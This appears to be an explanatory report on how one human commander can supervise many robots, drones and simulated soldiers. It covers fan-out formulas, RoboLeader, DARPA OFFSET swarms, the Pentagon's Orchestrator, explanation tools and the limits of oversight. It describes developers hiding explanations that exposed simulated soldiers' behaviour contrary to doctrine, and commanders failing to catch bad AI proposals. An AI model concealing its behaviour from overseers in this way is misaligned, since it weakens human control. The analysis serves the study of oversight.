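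For a team of different units, Crandall and colleagues check whether each unit's neglect time is long enough for the commander to deal with all the others. A team might have two ground robots that each need 10 seconds of attention and can work alone for a minute, and a drone that needs 5 seconds and can work alone for 15. This team fails the check because the ground robots together take 20 seconds, which is longer than the drone can work alone. But the check assumes the commander deals with every unit once per round. If she went back to the drone after each ground robot, it would never be alone for more than 10 seconds, and she could manage all three.

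### Units that have to wait

The formula assumes that the commander turns to each unit the moment it needs her. In practice a unit may have to wait, either because she is busy with another one or because she hasn't noticed the problem. Cummings and Mitchell add this waiting time (WT) to the interaction time. If each robot in the example waits 12 seconds, the fan-out falls by half:

*fan-out = NT/(IT + WT) + 1 = 40/(8 + 12) + 1 = 3*

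To find out how much waiting matters, they had 12 people supervise four simulated drones on a mission to attack air defences. The drones flew their planned routes by themselves, and the participants changed the plans when something unexpected happened. Each participant used one of four displays:

- a table of targets and times
- a timeline with the same information
- a timeline that also highlighted busy periods ahead and suggested ways to avoid them
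- a timeline combined with software that armed and fired the weapons by itself, unless the participant stopped it within 30 seconds.

Each participant completed a quieter session with seven unexpected changes and a busier one with thirteen. In the busier session, including waiting time lowered the predicted fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on the display. The drop was 36% even when the software did the arming and firing.

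Most of the waiting came from problems that participants had not noticed. For example, someone would forget to fire at a target and leave the drone circling, or let a drone fly into a danger area. This waiting averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for drones waiting in a queue.

The display with suggestions distracted its users. They kept adjusting the schedule to avoid busy periods that had not happened yet, and some suggested changes solved one conflict by creating another. Meanwhile, they lost track of the drones, and in the busier session they did not effectively control even four.

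Only three people used each display, so the ranking of the displays is uncertain. There is stronger evidence that unnoticed problems matter, since they accounted for 63% of all waiting in the quieter session and 72% in the busier one, with no significant difference between displays. A commander might therefore gain more from a good alert than from a faster way to give orders.

The revised formula treats waiting as if it used up the commander's time. That is reasonable for unnoticed problems, because Cummings and Mitchell counted this kind of waiting only when the participant was doing nothing else. It is harder to justify for queues, because while one drone waits, the commander is working on another, and the formula already counts that work as interaction time. Counting it twice makes the predicted fan-out too low, though probably not by much, since queues were a small part of the total.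 Cummings and Mitchell offer the result as an upper limit rather than an exact prediction.

### Coinciding crises and units that depend on each other

Both formulas use average times, but in combat several units often get into trouble at once. If an ambush stops three of the commander's six robots at the same moment, the last one waits 16 seconds before she starts on it. A team that looks manageable on average can therefore fail when several robots need her at the same time.

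The formulas also assume that each unit's work is independent of the others. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of two robots pushing a box by its corners. The operator has to alternate between them to keep the box straight. With work like this, the effort can grow faster than the number of robots. In Full Spectrum Command, one squad that can't secure the outside of a building may hold up three others.

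One person can direct more units if the units coordinate themselves. A commander who can direct six robots one at a time could direct six groups of ten with about the same effort, provided that one order covers a group and the robots in it work out who does what.

Interaction time also varies. Olsen and Goodrich divide an interaction into four parts: choosing a robot, understanding its situation, planning what it should do and expressing that as an order. With more robots, choosing takes longer, and understanding becomes harder because the commander has more to remember and has been away from each robot for longer. They suspect that this difficulty limits fan-out more than anything else, however capable the robots are.

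Software can choose the next robot for the operator, but it may choose badly. If it goes through the robots in a fixed order, one that needs urgent help has to wait its turn. If it picks the robot that has made the least progress, it may keep sending her back to one she should abandon because its wheel is broken. She may also take longer to understand a robot's situation when she doesn't know why the software picked it.

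Trust also affects neglect time. A commander who doubts a robot's abilities steps in before she needs to and gives it more cautious goals, which shortens its neglect time even though the robot is no less capable.

Researchers can also estimate fan-out without measuring these times, by adding robots until the team's performance stops improving. *RoboLeader* (Chen, Barnes and Qu, 2011) cites a 2009 review by Wang and colleagues of studies in which one person supervised several ground robots searching for targets. Performance stopped improving at 4 to 9 or more robots, depending on the robots' autonomy and the demands of the environment. Cummings and Mitchell cite earlier simulations in which one person controlled from 1 to 12 aircraft or 1 to 8 ground vehicles. In the simulated robot game RoboFlag, flexible orders stopped helping once players had eight robots, which is consistent with these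 ranges.

Performance can plateau for reasons other than the limits of the commander's attention. A third robot adds nothing if there are only two targets, and robots that all start in the same corner get in each other's way. A figure such as "six robots per person" is therefore of little use without a description of the robots, the task and the interface.

### RoboLeader: a software agent between operator and robots

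One way to direct more robots is through a software agent that manages them. The US Army Research Laboratory developed one called RoboLeader. It collects information from a team of simulated ground robots, plans their routes and sends them waypoints. The operator deals mainly with RoboLeader and has more attention left for other work.

In an early experiment, participants searched for targets with four or eight simulated robots. Those who had RoboLeader finished missions about 13% faster than those who didn't, but did not find significantly more targets. With eight robots, participants found significantly fewer targets than with four and reported a higher workload.

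Chen and colleagues then gave 28 people a harder job with four simulated ground robots. Participants had to corner a truck moving slowly through a town, using at least two robots, while a simulated drone reported the truck's position. At the same time, they had to watch video from all four robots and mark any armed insurgents they saw. Each participant did this under four conditions, two of which added bar graphs showing how well the robots were closing in.

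| Condition | Who chose the destinations | Who planned the routes | Participants who trapped the truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Participant | Participant | 63% |
| Semi-autonomous, without graphs | Participant | RoboLeader | 96% |
| Semi-autonomous, with graphs | Participant | RoboLeader | 86% |
| Fully automated, with graphs | RoboLeader, subject to the participant's changes | RoboLeader | 86% |

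Chen and colleagues summarise this as 63% success without RoboLeader and 89% with it. The 89% is the average of the three conditions with RoboLeader, not the result for full automation. Even under "full automation", participants could still accept, change or reject every plan, so the name overstates how much was automated.

The fully automated condition got the best score for how well the robots surrounded the truck, but RoboLeader's algorithm calculated that score, so its own plans were likely to do well on it. People who chose the destinations themselves did at least as well at trapping the truck. The gap between 96% and 86% amounts to about three participants, too few to conclude that automating the destinations did any harm, while automating the routes clearly helped.

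RoboLeader again made no difference to the search. Participants found between 61% and 64% of the insurgents in every condition, and their situation awareness did not differ either. They reported a lower workload with RoboLeader, averaging 58 on a standard scale compared with 64 under manual control. RoboLeader probably reduced workload but not search performance because it took over the route planning and left people to watch all four videos. In terms of the formula, it shortened the part of the interaction time spent on planning but not the part spent watching video.

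Under manual control, 70% of frequent video-game players trapped the truck, compared with 43% of the rest. A fan-out measured on practised players could therefore be too high for other operators. The truck was moving at only about 3 miles an hour, which made the chase fairly easy. Chen and colleagues think RoboLeader might have helped more with a faster truck.

### More than 170 real vehicles in the OFFSET exercises

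In DARPA's Offensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET) programme, one person directed far more than nine robots, and the vehicles were real. The programme aimed to use up to 250 small drones and ground robots together in towns. Teams tested their systems at military training sites with streets and buildings, searching for tags that represented doors, bombs and enemy fighters.

The CCAST team designed its system so that one operator could launch and monitor up to 250 vehicles. Brown and Adams (2023), in *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm*, report that the team's fleet for the final exercise had 183 vehicles, 44 on the ground and 139 in the air. That was the total available, and the number the team deployed varied from shift to shift. All the vehicles were small commercial models costing about $750 to $3,900 each.

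Nobody could direct such a fleet one vehicle at a time. At 8 seconds per vehicle, a single round of all 183 would take 24 minutes. The drones' batteries lasted only 10 to 20 minutes, so many would have landed before the commander reached them.

CCAST's commander gave orders to groups instead, through a virtual-reality display. The team prepared a mission plan beforehand, much as the captain does in Full Spectrum Command, and the commander started the whole plan or one phase of it. She could also add orders during the mission, such as to survey a building. A program called the dispatcher then chose the nearest free drones with suitable cameras, four for the sides of the building and one for the roof. Each drone planned its own route and flew home when it had finished or its battery ran low. If the order took 8 seconds to give, the commander would spend less than 2 seconds per drone.

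At this scale, the vehicles got in each other's way, a limit that even a commander with unlimited attention would have faced. DARPA deliberately kept the launch area small. The vehicles' satellite positioning could be wrong by as much as 5 metres, so the team tried to keep them 5 metres apart. A blocked drone had to hover while it looked for another path, which used up its battery. Brown and Adams cite earlier research in which adding robots at first improved a swarm's performance and later reduced it, because the robots interfered with one another.

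Another OFFSET team, from the defence company Northrop Grumman, built a system called RISE. At the final exercise in November 2021, one user controlled 174 real vehicles with it, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. The user drew gestures on a map to order tactics, which are similar to Playbook's plays. For a tactic such as "overhead scan", the software divides an area into regions and sends vehicles to cover them.

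These demonstrations show that one person can send orders to more than 170 vehicles, but they do not show that she would quickly notice a vehicle doing something wrong. Unlike the RoboLeader experiments, they made no comparisons that could separate the effect of the interface from the effects of the plan, the vehicles and the people helping. Even if supervision on this scale works, it may not count as human judgement.

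### The people behind one operator

Northrop Grumman's user worked with other people. Taranta and colleagues describe five human roles that the RISE team settled on during its field exercises, based on how much responsibility one person could handle without being overloaded.

| Role | Work |
|---|---|
| Swarm commander | Sets the objectives, makes and changes the plan, and coordinates the others |
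| Swarm operator | Turns the plan into tactics and orders them from the swarm |
| Swarm health engineer | Monitors the network and the vehicles, and fixes faults remotely |
| Field operations officer | Organises launches, recovery, maintenance and safety |
| Field support staff | Recover vehicles and prepare them to go out again |

"One operator" therefore means that one person sends the orders. If each role had been filled by one person, 174 vehicles would be about 35 per person, but the true figure was lower because field support was a team. This is still impressive compared with a drone that needs several people to fly it, but an army that counted only the operator would badly underestimate how many people it had to train.

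RISE also divides command between a swarm commander and an operator. The commander decides what the swarm should do, and the operator gives it the orders and may also suggest tactics. Similarly, in the Fort Knox tests, staff at the controls turned the commanders' orders into commands for simulated vehicles. An operator who misunderstands the plan may send the wrong orders to 174 vehicles.

In CCAST, one person both directed the mission and gave the orders. Software could send a replacement when a drone's battery ran low, so the commander did not have to, but staff still changed the batteries by hand. Keeping all 139 drones in the air continuously would have required a landing and a battery change every 4 to 9 seconds.

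Taranta and colleagues expect better hardware to reduce the need for field support, but they don't say the same of the health engineer, whom the operator can ask to investigate errors or command a single vehicle. Without that help, one faulty drone could lower fan-out by taking up minutes of the operator's time while the rest of the swarm waited.

Civil aviation researchers describe the staffing more openly. *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations*, in NASA's collection, concerns teams of *m* remote pilots who share control of *N* aircraft. Three pilots with thirty aircraft have the same ratio as one pilot with ten, but a team member dealing with an emergency could pass some aircraft to the other two, which a lone commander can't do.

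### When the number of units changes

Fan-out is a single number, but the size of a real team changes as drones break, land to recharge or rejoin the mission. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) tested how such changes affect the person watching. They showed 34 people seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours flying in a flock. One drone vanished partway through, and participants reported its colour and rated their mental workload from 1 to 7.

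Sixteen people watched clips showing between 4 and 20 drones, with the number staying the same or changing by two from one clip to the next. Compared with when the number stayed the same, they rated their workload the same or lower after two were added, and the same or higher after two were removed. A clip with ten drones could therefore feel harder after one with twelve than after one with eight, though accuracy hardly changed. Hunt and colleagues call this lingering effort "workload residue".

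The other eighteen people saw between 8 and 24 drones, with changes of up to 16. When the number changed by four, the workload ratings showed a similar pattern. When it changed by eight or more, the pattern disappeared, and accuracy changed instead. People were less accurate after a big increase than after no change, and slightly more accurate after a big decrease. Several described sudden increases as stressful or said they panicked.

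Hunt and colleagues suggest that designers could add drones gradually to ease operators in, and use large changes to "shock" them out of the residue. Adding drones gradually seems sensible if the mission allows it. Deliberate shocks are harder to recommend, because large increases made people less accurate, and removing eight working drones would sacrifice too much capability just to give the operator a rest.

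The effects were modest, and the task was very different from command because participants gave no orders. Hunt and colleagues also acknowledge that real software could report that a drone had vanished. Still, the results are a reason to test commanders with teams that change size, because someone who can manage twelve drones throughout a mission may not cope as well when six of them arrive at once.

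### The Pentagon's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator

The Pentagon is now trying to have one operator direct a mixed fleet outside research exercises. On 13 January 2026, its Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) launched the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator challenge with the US Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. DIU (2026) offered up to $100 million for software that turns spoken, typed or touch-based orders into instructions for unmanned vehicles of different makes. Companies must pass each of several increasingly difficult trials to stay in the challenge.

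The operator should need no special training, according to Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026). One of the sample orders in the guidance to companies is "place crafts 1-5 in echelon left", a diagonal formation. Another is for vehicles to stay where they are and save their batteries until they get new orders, unless a threat crosses a certain line. The order to wait could give the vehicles a very long neglect time, because they need nothing from the operator until a threat crosses the line. If one does, they might all need the operator's attention at once.

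In a much smaller related Pentagon experiment on 8 January, one drone led three others in an attack on three simulated tanks. Auterion, whose software coordinated the drones, told Breaking Defense that a single human operator designated the targets and left the details to the software. The ratio of four drones to one operator is within the range of the older studies, although this operator had much less to do for each drone.

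On 19 November 2026 the Pentagon announced that the Orchestrator programme had advanced (Newsroom America, *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets*, 2026). A Navy SEAL who works on it said that the software reduces operators' workload, but the announcement included no measurements to support this. The Pentagon says it will publish the results when the challenge ends. To be comparable with the research on fan-out, those results would need to include the number of vehicles, how long they waited for attention and how many other people were helping.

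The guidance also covers lost connections, which the fan-out formulas ignore. Enemy jamming or obstacles may cut the operator off from some of her vehicles, so the software has to work with an unreliable connection. It must also show her realistically which vehicles she can reach and what they are doing on their own, "preventing false assumptions of control". If jamming has cut off fifteen of the forty vehicles on her screen, she is directing only twenty-five. The other fifteen are following their last orders, which she can't change until the connection returns.

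## After-action review: explanations and training value

A captain in Full Spectrum Command can't see how his orders turn into his soldiers' actions, so the developers worried that players would blame the AI for their own mistakes. Van Lent and colleagues therefore added software to trace the soldiers' behaviour back to the captain's order, and called it Explainable AI.

The idea of having programs explain their decisions came partly from medicine. In the 1970s, programs such as MYCIN used test results to diagnose illnesses and suggest treatments. Doctors would not accept a diagnosis without an explanation, so the programs also had to show how they had reached it. A doctor needs the explanation before treating the patient, but the captain gets his only in the after-action review, a structured discussion after the mission of what happened, why, and how to do better. That is too late to save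 the mission, but the explanation can help him plan the next one.

### Replaying the mission

While the captain is fighting, the game writes a log to the hard drive. It adds a record whenever a soldier fires at someone, a unit forms, changes or receives a task, or a task changes status. The record of a shot includes the weapon, the range, the chance of a hit and the effect on the target. The record of a task includes the larger task it came from, so the software can later work out which of the captain's orders a squad was carrying out. One mission produces thousands or tens of thousands of these records.

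Nobody could read them all in a review, so the software picks out nine kinds of event and marks them on a timeline below the replay. Six are the death or wounding of a friendly soldier, an enemy or a civilian. The other three are a friendly unit's first contact with the enemy, a platoon starting a task and a platoon completing one. The marks are blue for the captain's units, red for the enemy and white for civilians. A cluster of marks probably means that something important happened.

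The captain and his instructor can jump from a mark to the time and place of the event. They can pause, rewind, and watch from above with a camera that moves anywhere on the map. Other screens show the captain's original plan, casualty and ammunition figures, and the enemy's plan.

The choice of events affects what people are likely to discuss. "First contact" means the first time a soldier in the unit fires at the enemy, so a squad that comes under fire and takes cover without shooting back gets no contact mark. The list also omits a platoon abandoning its task. If the captain forgets to send a go code and 2nd platoon waits outside the school for ten minutes, the timeline shows nothing for that period unless someone is shot. The delay may be the captain's worst mistake of the mission, but the instructor would have to notice the gap and compare it with the plan.

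Later software let experts decide which events were important. *Public Releasable Publications Bibliography* (Tran, Antonova and colleagues, 2022) summarises a 2005 report on ViSSA, which detects significant events in virtual infantry exercises and replays them for the review. Experts write its rules, which combine an event with a condition and are meant to assess every exercise against doctrine consistently. A rule could presumably catch the forgotten go code if an expert had anticipated that mistake.

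### Five questions about a platoon

During the replay, the captain can click on any friendly soldier and choose from a menu of five questions. The answers describe the soldier's whole platoon at that moment in the mission.

| Question | What the answer contains |
|---|---|
| What is the platoon's mission? | The platoon's task and the next smaller tasks within it |
| What is the platoon's mission status? | Whether each of those tasks is active, waiting or complete |
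| How is the platoon task organized? | The squads and the number of soldiers in each |
| How many soldiers are in the platoon? | The total, and how many of them are dead or wounded |
| What is the platoon's ammo status? | Green, red or black for each type of weapon |

A typical answer about mission status begins "2nd platoon's clear building task is active." It then lists 1st squad's task of securing the perimeter as active and 2nd squad's assault as waiting. The software builds these answers by filling sentence templates with details from the log. Because the captain chooses questions from a fixed menu, the software can answer every one of them, which isn't guaranteed in systems that take orders in ordinary language.

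This answer would help a captain whose assault never started. He might have heard nothing on the radio during the mission, and now he can see that one squad was still working on the perimeter while another waited. But he has to make the connection himself, because the answer doesn't mention that the assault depends on the perimeter.

Some of the other answers need careful reading. Ammunition stays green until the platoon has used 75% of it, so a platoon with 30% left looks well supplied. The game also keeps dead and wounded soldiers in a unit's headcount, so the answer on organisation could list a squad of nine when only four can still fight. The captain would need to ask about casualties as well, and that answer gives a figure only for the whole platoon.

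None of the five questions begins with "why", because the software has no record of the reasons behind its steps. A captain who wants to know why he has to secure the perimeter before assaulting the building can ask an instructor, but a captain practising alone would have to look it up or guess.

The developers considered writing a reason into every task but rejected this as unwieldy, since programmers would have to write a new explanation whenever they added or changed a task. If they forgot, the explanation would not match what the soldiers did. Van Lent and colleagues preferred to give the software the principles behind the tactics and let a planner work out the steps. The software could then answer a "why" question by retracing the planner's steps, and the explanation would always match the behaviour because both came from the same source.

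The planner that the team connected to the game in 2005 already worked a little like this, adding a step because another step needed it. People would still have to write down the principles, which could be hard when the Army's own experts disagreed about the doctrine.

Gomboc, Solomon and colleagues write in *Design Recommendations to Support Automated Explanation and Tutoring* that developers typically build simulated soldiers to behave well enough during an exercise and don't plan for anyone to question them afterwards. Lane, Core and colleagues, from the same institute, describe a later tool that lets simulated units answer questions about their activities, and they also describe work on adding an automated tutor. A menu of questions helps only players who suspect that something went wrong, so a tutor could be useful to a player who won by luck and may see no reason to ask.

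### The explanations that the developers removed

Early versions of the game also explained what squads and fire teams were doing. The developers removed these explanations partly to keep captains focused on their platoons and partly because they had exposed behaviour that didn't match US Army doctrine.

The explanations revealed departures that a person watching the soldiers would not have noticed, which is useful to anyone who wants to check a system. The developers responded by hiding the evidence from players and apparently did not change the behaviour.

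There is a reasonable case for what the developers did. The game was meant to teach captains, who don't direct fire teams in person. A captain who read a detailed account of an incorrect room-clearing drill might have learned the wrong drill, or lost confidence in the rest of the exercise. Fixing the behaviour would also have taken time that the developers may have needed for work that mattered more to the training.

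The developers' decision to remove some questions looks worse for an officer who has to judge whether the simulated soldiers follow doctrine. Suppose he clicks on fifty soldiers and asks each one all five questions. Every answer could be accurate and consistent with doctrine, and he might reasonably conclude that the soldiers follow it, even though he tested them only on the questions the developers left in. To learn more from the answers, he would need to know which questions they removed and why.

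The developers could have given students the simple menu and let instructors and Army reviewers keep the full one, because the log still recorded the tasks of smaller units and the software could still mark them on the timeline. A reviewer could then have compared a random sample of explanations with the log. These developers disclosed the removal in a published paper, but a buyer can't count on every developer to do that.

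### Debrief: running a decision again

*Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves* (Johnson, 1994) describes Debrief, an earlier system that could answer some "why" questions about the decisions of a simulated fighter pilot in ModSAF. After a mission, Debrief produced a summary, and the user could select a statement in it and ask for the reasons.

Suppose the user asks why the pilot started using his weapons. Debrief restores the situation at that moment and has the pilot's software make the decision again, disconnected from the simulation. If the decision is the same, Debrief removes one detail of the situation and tries again. When removing a detail changes the decision, Debrief counts that detail as a reason and records what the pilot would have done instead.

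In Johnson's example this took seven reruns, two to establish that the enemy aircraft mattered to the decision and five to identify which facts about it mattered. The pilot made the decision partly because he had already chosen an interception path and the rules of engagement allowed him to attack. Under slightly different circumstances, he would have flown closer first. The user could then ask why the pilot believed the rules allowed an attack. Debrief's explanation was that the aircraft was known to be hostile, the pilot had identified it electronically, and a friendly surveillance aircraft had confirmed this.

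A similar method would have improved the answers in Full Spectrum Command. To explain why 2nd squad entered a building, the software could rerun the decision without the fact that the perimeter was secure. The squad would wait, so the captain would learn that it had gone in because the perimeter was secure. He still wouldn't learn why soldiers should secure a perimeter at all, because a rerun only identifies what a decision depended on.

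Debrief could also miss reasons. Johnson points out that it might not detect that a decision depended on something being absent, such as a pilot attacking because no friendly aircraft was nearby. Programmers could get round this by recording the missing information as "unknown". Because Debrief removes details one at a time, it could also miss reasons when either of two facts would have been enough. If a pilot would turn back if he was short of fuel or out of missiles, and both were true, removing either one would change nothing, so Debrief would list neither as a reason.

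US Naval Reserve fighter pilots who tried Debrief found its explanations extremely helpful for checking the simulated pilot's behaviour and building confidence in it. They often wanted to question statements within the explanations, so Johnson added a way to ask about the simulated pilot's beliefs. Expert scrutiny thus led to more explanation in Debrief, whereas the awkward explanations in Full Spectrum Command disappeared. Johnson reports the pilots' reactions but doesn't measure whether they caught more mistakes, and greater confidence is an advantage only if the simulated pilot's behaviour warrants it.

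Van Lent and colleagues borrowed the idea of recording a mission and recalling its state during the review. They did not adopt the reruns, because they thought Debrief relied too much on features of Soar, the architecture that controlled the pilot. Johnson considered the technique more general, although it used those features. Any game that used it would need to restore the situation exactly and run its decision-making software separately from the battle.

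### The Army's 2003 evaluation

Van Lent and colleagues report that when the U.S. Army Research Institute evaluated Full Spectrum Command in 2003, 88% of the soldiers rated its fidelity as excellent or adequate. 60% thought the game had high training value, and 18% thought it had little or none. The fidelity result is hard to interpret because it combines two ratings, and most of the 88% might have found the game's fidelity only adequate.

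The soldiers ranked their own units' tactical behaviour as the area where fidelity mattered most, followed by the enemy's. Van Lent and colleagues take this to mean that the soldiers were watching the AI closely and that most found it acceptable. This is plausible, but the 88% refers to the game overall, so a player might have liked the buildings and radio traffic more than the behaviour of his platoons. The results did not cover the explanation system, and the developers were still planning a separate evaluation of it in 2004.

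Scott Beal and R. E. Christ wrote the original report, *Training Effectiveness Evaluation of the Full Spectrum Command Game* (2004). Its abstract, which Tran and colleagues reprint, describes a more ambitious study than these percentages suggest. Fifty-four officers on the captains' course at Fort Benning took part. Half did only their normal course work on urban attacks, and the other half also played the game. The evaluators then had each officer command a light infantry company in Janus, another Army simulation, to assess how well he adapted his decisions.

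Only about 27 officers therefore played the game, though a later summary by the U.S. Army Research Institute states that all 54 used it. If all 27 answered the questionnaire, the 60% who saw high training value were about 16 people and the 18% who saw little or none were about five.

The Janus exercise could have shown whether playing the game improved command, but shortcomings in the experimental procedures prevented Beal and Christ from properly comparing the two groups' decisions. They concluded cautiously that the game could offer tactical experience with "potential training value". Even a proper comparison would have left some doubt, because the players had the game on top of the normal course and might have done better simply because they had more practice of any kind.

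The officers' military experience also makes their opinions harder to interpret, because it was related both to how much training value they saw in the game and to how adaptively they made decisions in Janus. If the officers who liked the game had also commanded better, their experience might have explained both the opinion and the performance.

The Army began using Full Spectrum Command without waiting for better evidence. By 2004, about a fifth of the instructors on the captains' course were using it, and van Lent and colleagues expected more to do so once they had suitable graphics cards and training. US soldiers had also used it in Afghanistan to train captains in the new Afghan National Army.

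### Does practice with simulated units improve command?

Militaries had adopted games for training before there was much evidence that they worked. Whitney, Temby and Stephens (2013), in *A review of the effectiveness of game-based training for dismounted soldiers*, found few empirical studies and warned that games might even harm performance. For example, a captain who had learned to beat the scripted enemy in Full Spectrum Command could gain confidence from the exercise while becoming less capable.

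One pilot study shows why researchers need to separate what students feel they have learned from what they can do. Baxter, Ross and colleagues (2004), in *Leveraging Commercial Video Game Technology to Improve Military Decision Skills*, studied 14 students on a US Marine Corps course for infantry platoon sergeants. Seven trained with Close Combat Marine, a computer game about small-unit infantry combat. The other seven did paper exercises, in which they had 15 minutes to make a plan, then presented it on a sand table (a model of the terrain) for their instructor and classmates to criticise. The researchers matched the groups for years of service and military speciality.

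The students who played the game found it less boring than the other group found the paper exercises, and were much keener to do more sessions. They also felt that it had improved their teamwork and their sense of how long tactics take, but the scored tests did not show the same advantage for the game.

| Subject | What students reported | What the tests measured |
|---|---|---|
| Terrain | The game gave a better understanding of it | The paper group scored higher, averaging 2.4 out of 5 against 1.7 |
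| Timing | The game group reported a much greater improvement | No significant difference |
| Predicting how a fight would develop | The paper group reported slightly more benefit | The paper group did better in one session |
| Course knowledge | No comparable question | The game group averaged 67.5 correct answers in the final exam and the paper group 64, not a significant difference |

The terrain results are the most striking, because the students' opinion contradicts their scores. With seven people in each group and so many measures, however, one or two differences could easily have arisen by chance. Both groups also tended to score lower on the main planning test after the training than before it, which makes it hard to conclude much about learning from that test. Baxter and colleagues attribute the lower scores to fatigue after long days.

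The tests may also have favoured the paper group. Students had to write plans, justify them and predict what would happen next, which the paper exercises had practised. The game group had spent its time carrying plans out, but none of the tests put students in command of a battle in progress. The study shows that enthusiasm is a poor measure of learning, but it doesn't show that the game was worse preparation for command.

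The instructors saw advantages in both methods. They liked that the game showed losses and let students retry a mission with different tactics. But they noticed that some students forgot the simulated dead stood for real people and lost interest in the learning objectives because "they just wanted to kill". Some students still needed technical help after three sessions. One instructor suggested planning on the sand table, fighting the plan in the game and then discussing it, a sequence close to the three phases of Full Spectrum Command.

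### LG-RAID: a better plan or a better planner?

LG-RAID, an Army simulation for companies and smaller units, is closer to Full Spectrum Command because the user also enters his plan as an execution matrix. He adds the expected enemy forces, and the software plays out both sides faster than real time. It then shows an animation of the battle with estimates of casualties and ammunition use. He can change the plan and run it again, so he practises planning without having to command the units during the fight.

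For *Measuring Training Effectiveness of Lightweight Game-based Constructive Simulation* (2015), Stevens, Eifert and colleagues recruited ten recent graduates of the captains' course, one of whom withdrew at the last minute. The graduates spent a day learning the LG-RAID software, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to plan with it or with traditional tools such as map boards and PowerPoint. Each had five hours to plan an attack on a town by a company with armoured vehicles. An Army instructor then scored each plan from 1 to 7 on 11 measures.

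The instructor's scores measure performance, and the random assignment is a strength. Stevens and colleagues conclude that LG-RAID shows promise as a training tool. But the LG-RAID group could use the software while making the plans that the instructor scored. A good plan might show that the user had learned something from LG-RAID, or only that the software had found the user's mistakes, much as a spelling checker can improve a letter without improving the writer's spelling. To tell the difference, the researchers could have had everyone plan a second mission without the software.

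With nine people, one unusually good planner could also have changed the result noticeably. Two of the researchers worked for the company that developed LG-RAID, one as its chief executive, which is another reason for an independent repeat.

### Instructors, and a test away from the computer

The U.S. Army Research Institute drew together its evaluations of Full Spectrum Command, Full Spectrum Warrior and a third game, the Rapid Decision Trainer, which 195 lieutenants used to rehearse live-fire exercises. Soldiers saw more training value in a game when an instructor gave them feedback during the mission and in the after-action review. More sophisticated graphics did not raise their opinion of it.

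Beal found a similar view among the forty captains who tried DARWARS Ambush, the game in which people played nearly all the soldiers. On a seven-point scale, 83% leaned towards requiring a qualified instructor for the after-action review, and 9% leaned the other way. In that trial, the instructor asked the commander to explain his decisions and then discussed them with the whole group. The subordinates were in the room, so someone could ask a platoon leader why he had stopped, an option with no equivalent in Full Spectrum Command's five-question menu.

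The captains were unenthusiastic about the exercise, even though people played the subordinates. More than half gave it low marks for helping the commander understand how to lead a company, and only 9% said it had taught them anything new about how a commander should conduct urban operations. However, only one of the forty was playing the company commander, so nearly all of these opinions concern what somebody else might have learned. The computers also kept freezing, which caused vehicles to crash and soldiers to lose each other. These results therefore can't show that AI subordinates are just as good for practice. Beal knew of no published study that had directly compared training with human and AI subordinates.

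He also warns that soldiers may learn from a game even if they have a low opinion of it. The Marine students' opinions of terrain training suggest that high opinions can mislead too. The best evidence would come from watching people command after the training, without the software they trained on.

The U.S. Army Research Institute reports a small test of training software for platoon leaders that taught situation awareness through realistic missions. Cadets from the Royal Norwegian Naval Academy used it for about two and a half hours on average. Later, near the end of a field exercise designed to exhaust them, cadet squad leaders were ordered to attack a suspected enemy camp at once. When they arrived, they should have realised from the civilians there that it was a refugee camp. Two of the four leaders who had used the software refused to attack despite repeated pressure, while all four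 who had not used it attacked.

Eight squad leaders are far too few for a firm conclusion, and the software taught them to assess a situation rather than to command simulated units. But the test measured an important decision that the cadets had to make without the software's help. The Army could test a game like Full Spectrum Command in the same way. Some captains could practise in its virtual copy of McKenna while others spent the same time on paper exercises, and then both groups could command real soldiers at the real site. However, company exercises in the field take a great deal of time, money and people. Captains on the course rarely got to lead one, which was why they were given games.

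## When commanders accept, correct or override AI subordinates

A commander who delegates has to keep judging her units' choices while the mission runs. When a drone proposes a route or starts to follow one, she can leave it alone or step in, and either decision can be right or wrong. That gives four possible outcomes:

- She accepts good behaviour.
- She accepts bad behaviour, which researchers call misuse.
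- She corrects bad behaviour.
- She overrides good behaviour, which researchers call disuse.

Suppose three commanders each receive 100 proposals from their units, 90 good and 10 bad. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Commander | Good accepted | Bad accepted | Bad corrected | Good overridden | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 90% |
| B | 81 | 9 | 1 | 9 | 90% |
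| C | 80 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 90% |

All three commanders accept 90% of the proposals, so an army that recorded only approval rates could not distinguish between them. Commander A rejects every bad proposal. Commander B does as well as someone who rejects one proposal in ten at random. Commander C accepts every bad proposal and overrides ten good ones.

Counting correct decisions isn't enough either. A commander who approved everything without reading it would be right 90 times out of 100, which beats B and C. To judge the oversight, an evaluator needs both the share of good proposals the commander accepts and the share of bad ones she rejects.

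Researchers can easily calculate those rates in an experiment, because they decide in advance which proposals are bad. On a real mission, nobody sees what a unit would have done if the commander hadn't overridden it. Correcting a unit is also harder than rejecting its proposal, because the commander has to come up with a better order.

### Showing a commander the reasons for a plan

One way to help a commander tell good plans from bad is to show her more about them. Jessie Chen, who led the experiment in which people used RoboLeader to trap a truck, proposed a model for this with her colleagues in 2014. They called it Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency, or SAT. An "agent" here is software that plans or acts with some independence. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes three levels of information:

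- Level 1 covers the agent's current state, its goals and what it plans to do.
- Level 2 adds its reasoning, including the constraints it took into account.
- Level 3 adds what it expects to happen, how likely the plan is to succeed and what it is uncertain about.

If a drone planned to approach a bridge from behind the hills, level 1 would show the route. Level 2 would give the reason, that the river route is exposed to enemy fire, and level 3 would give the arrival time and note that fog might delay the drone. The levels don't have to come in order, and a commander in a hurry might need only the plan and its likely result.

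Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, tested the model on college students who directed several kinds of simulated unmanned vehicle. The students received a mission, a statement of the commander's intent and four intelligence messages, only two of which were relevant. An agent then recommended Plan A and offered Plan B as the alternative. The students had to compare the vehicles' speed, sensor coverage and capabilities, and choose Plan B when the recommendation was wrong.

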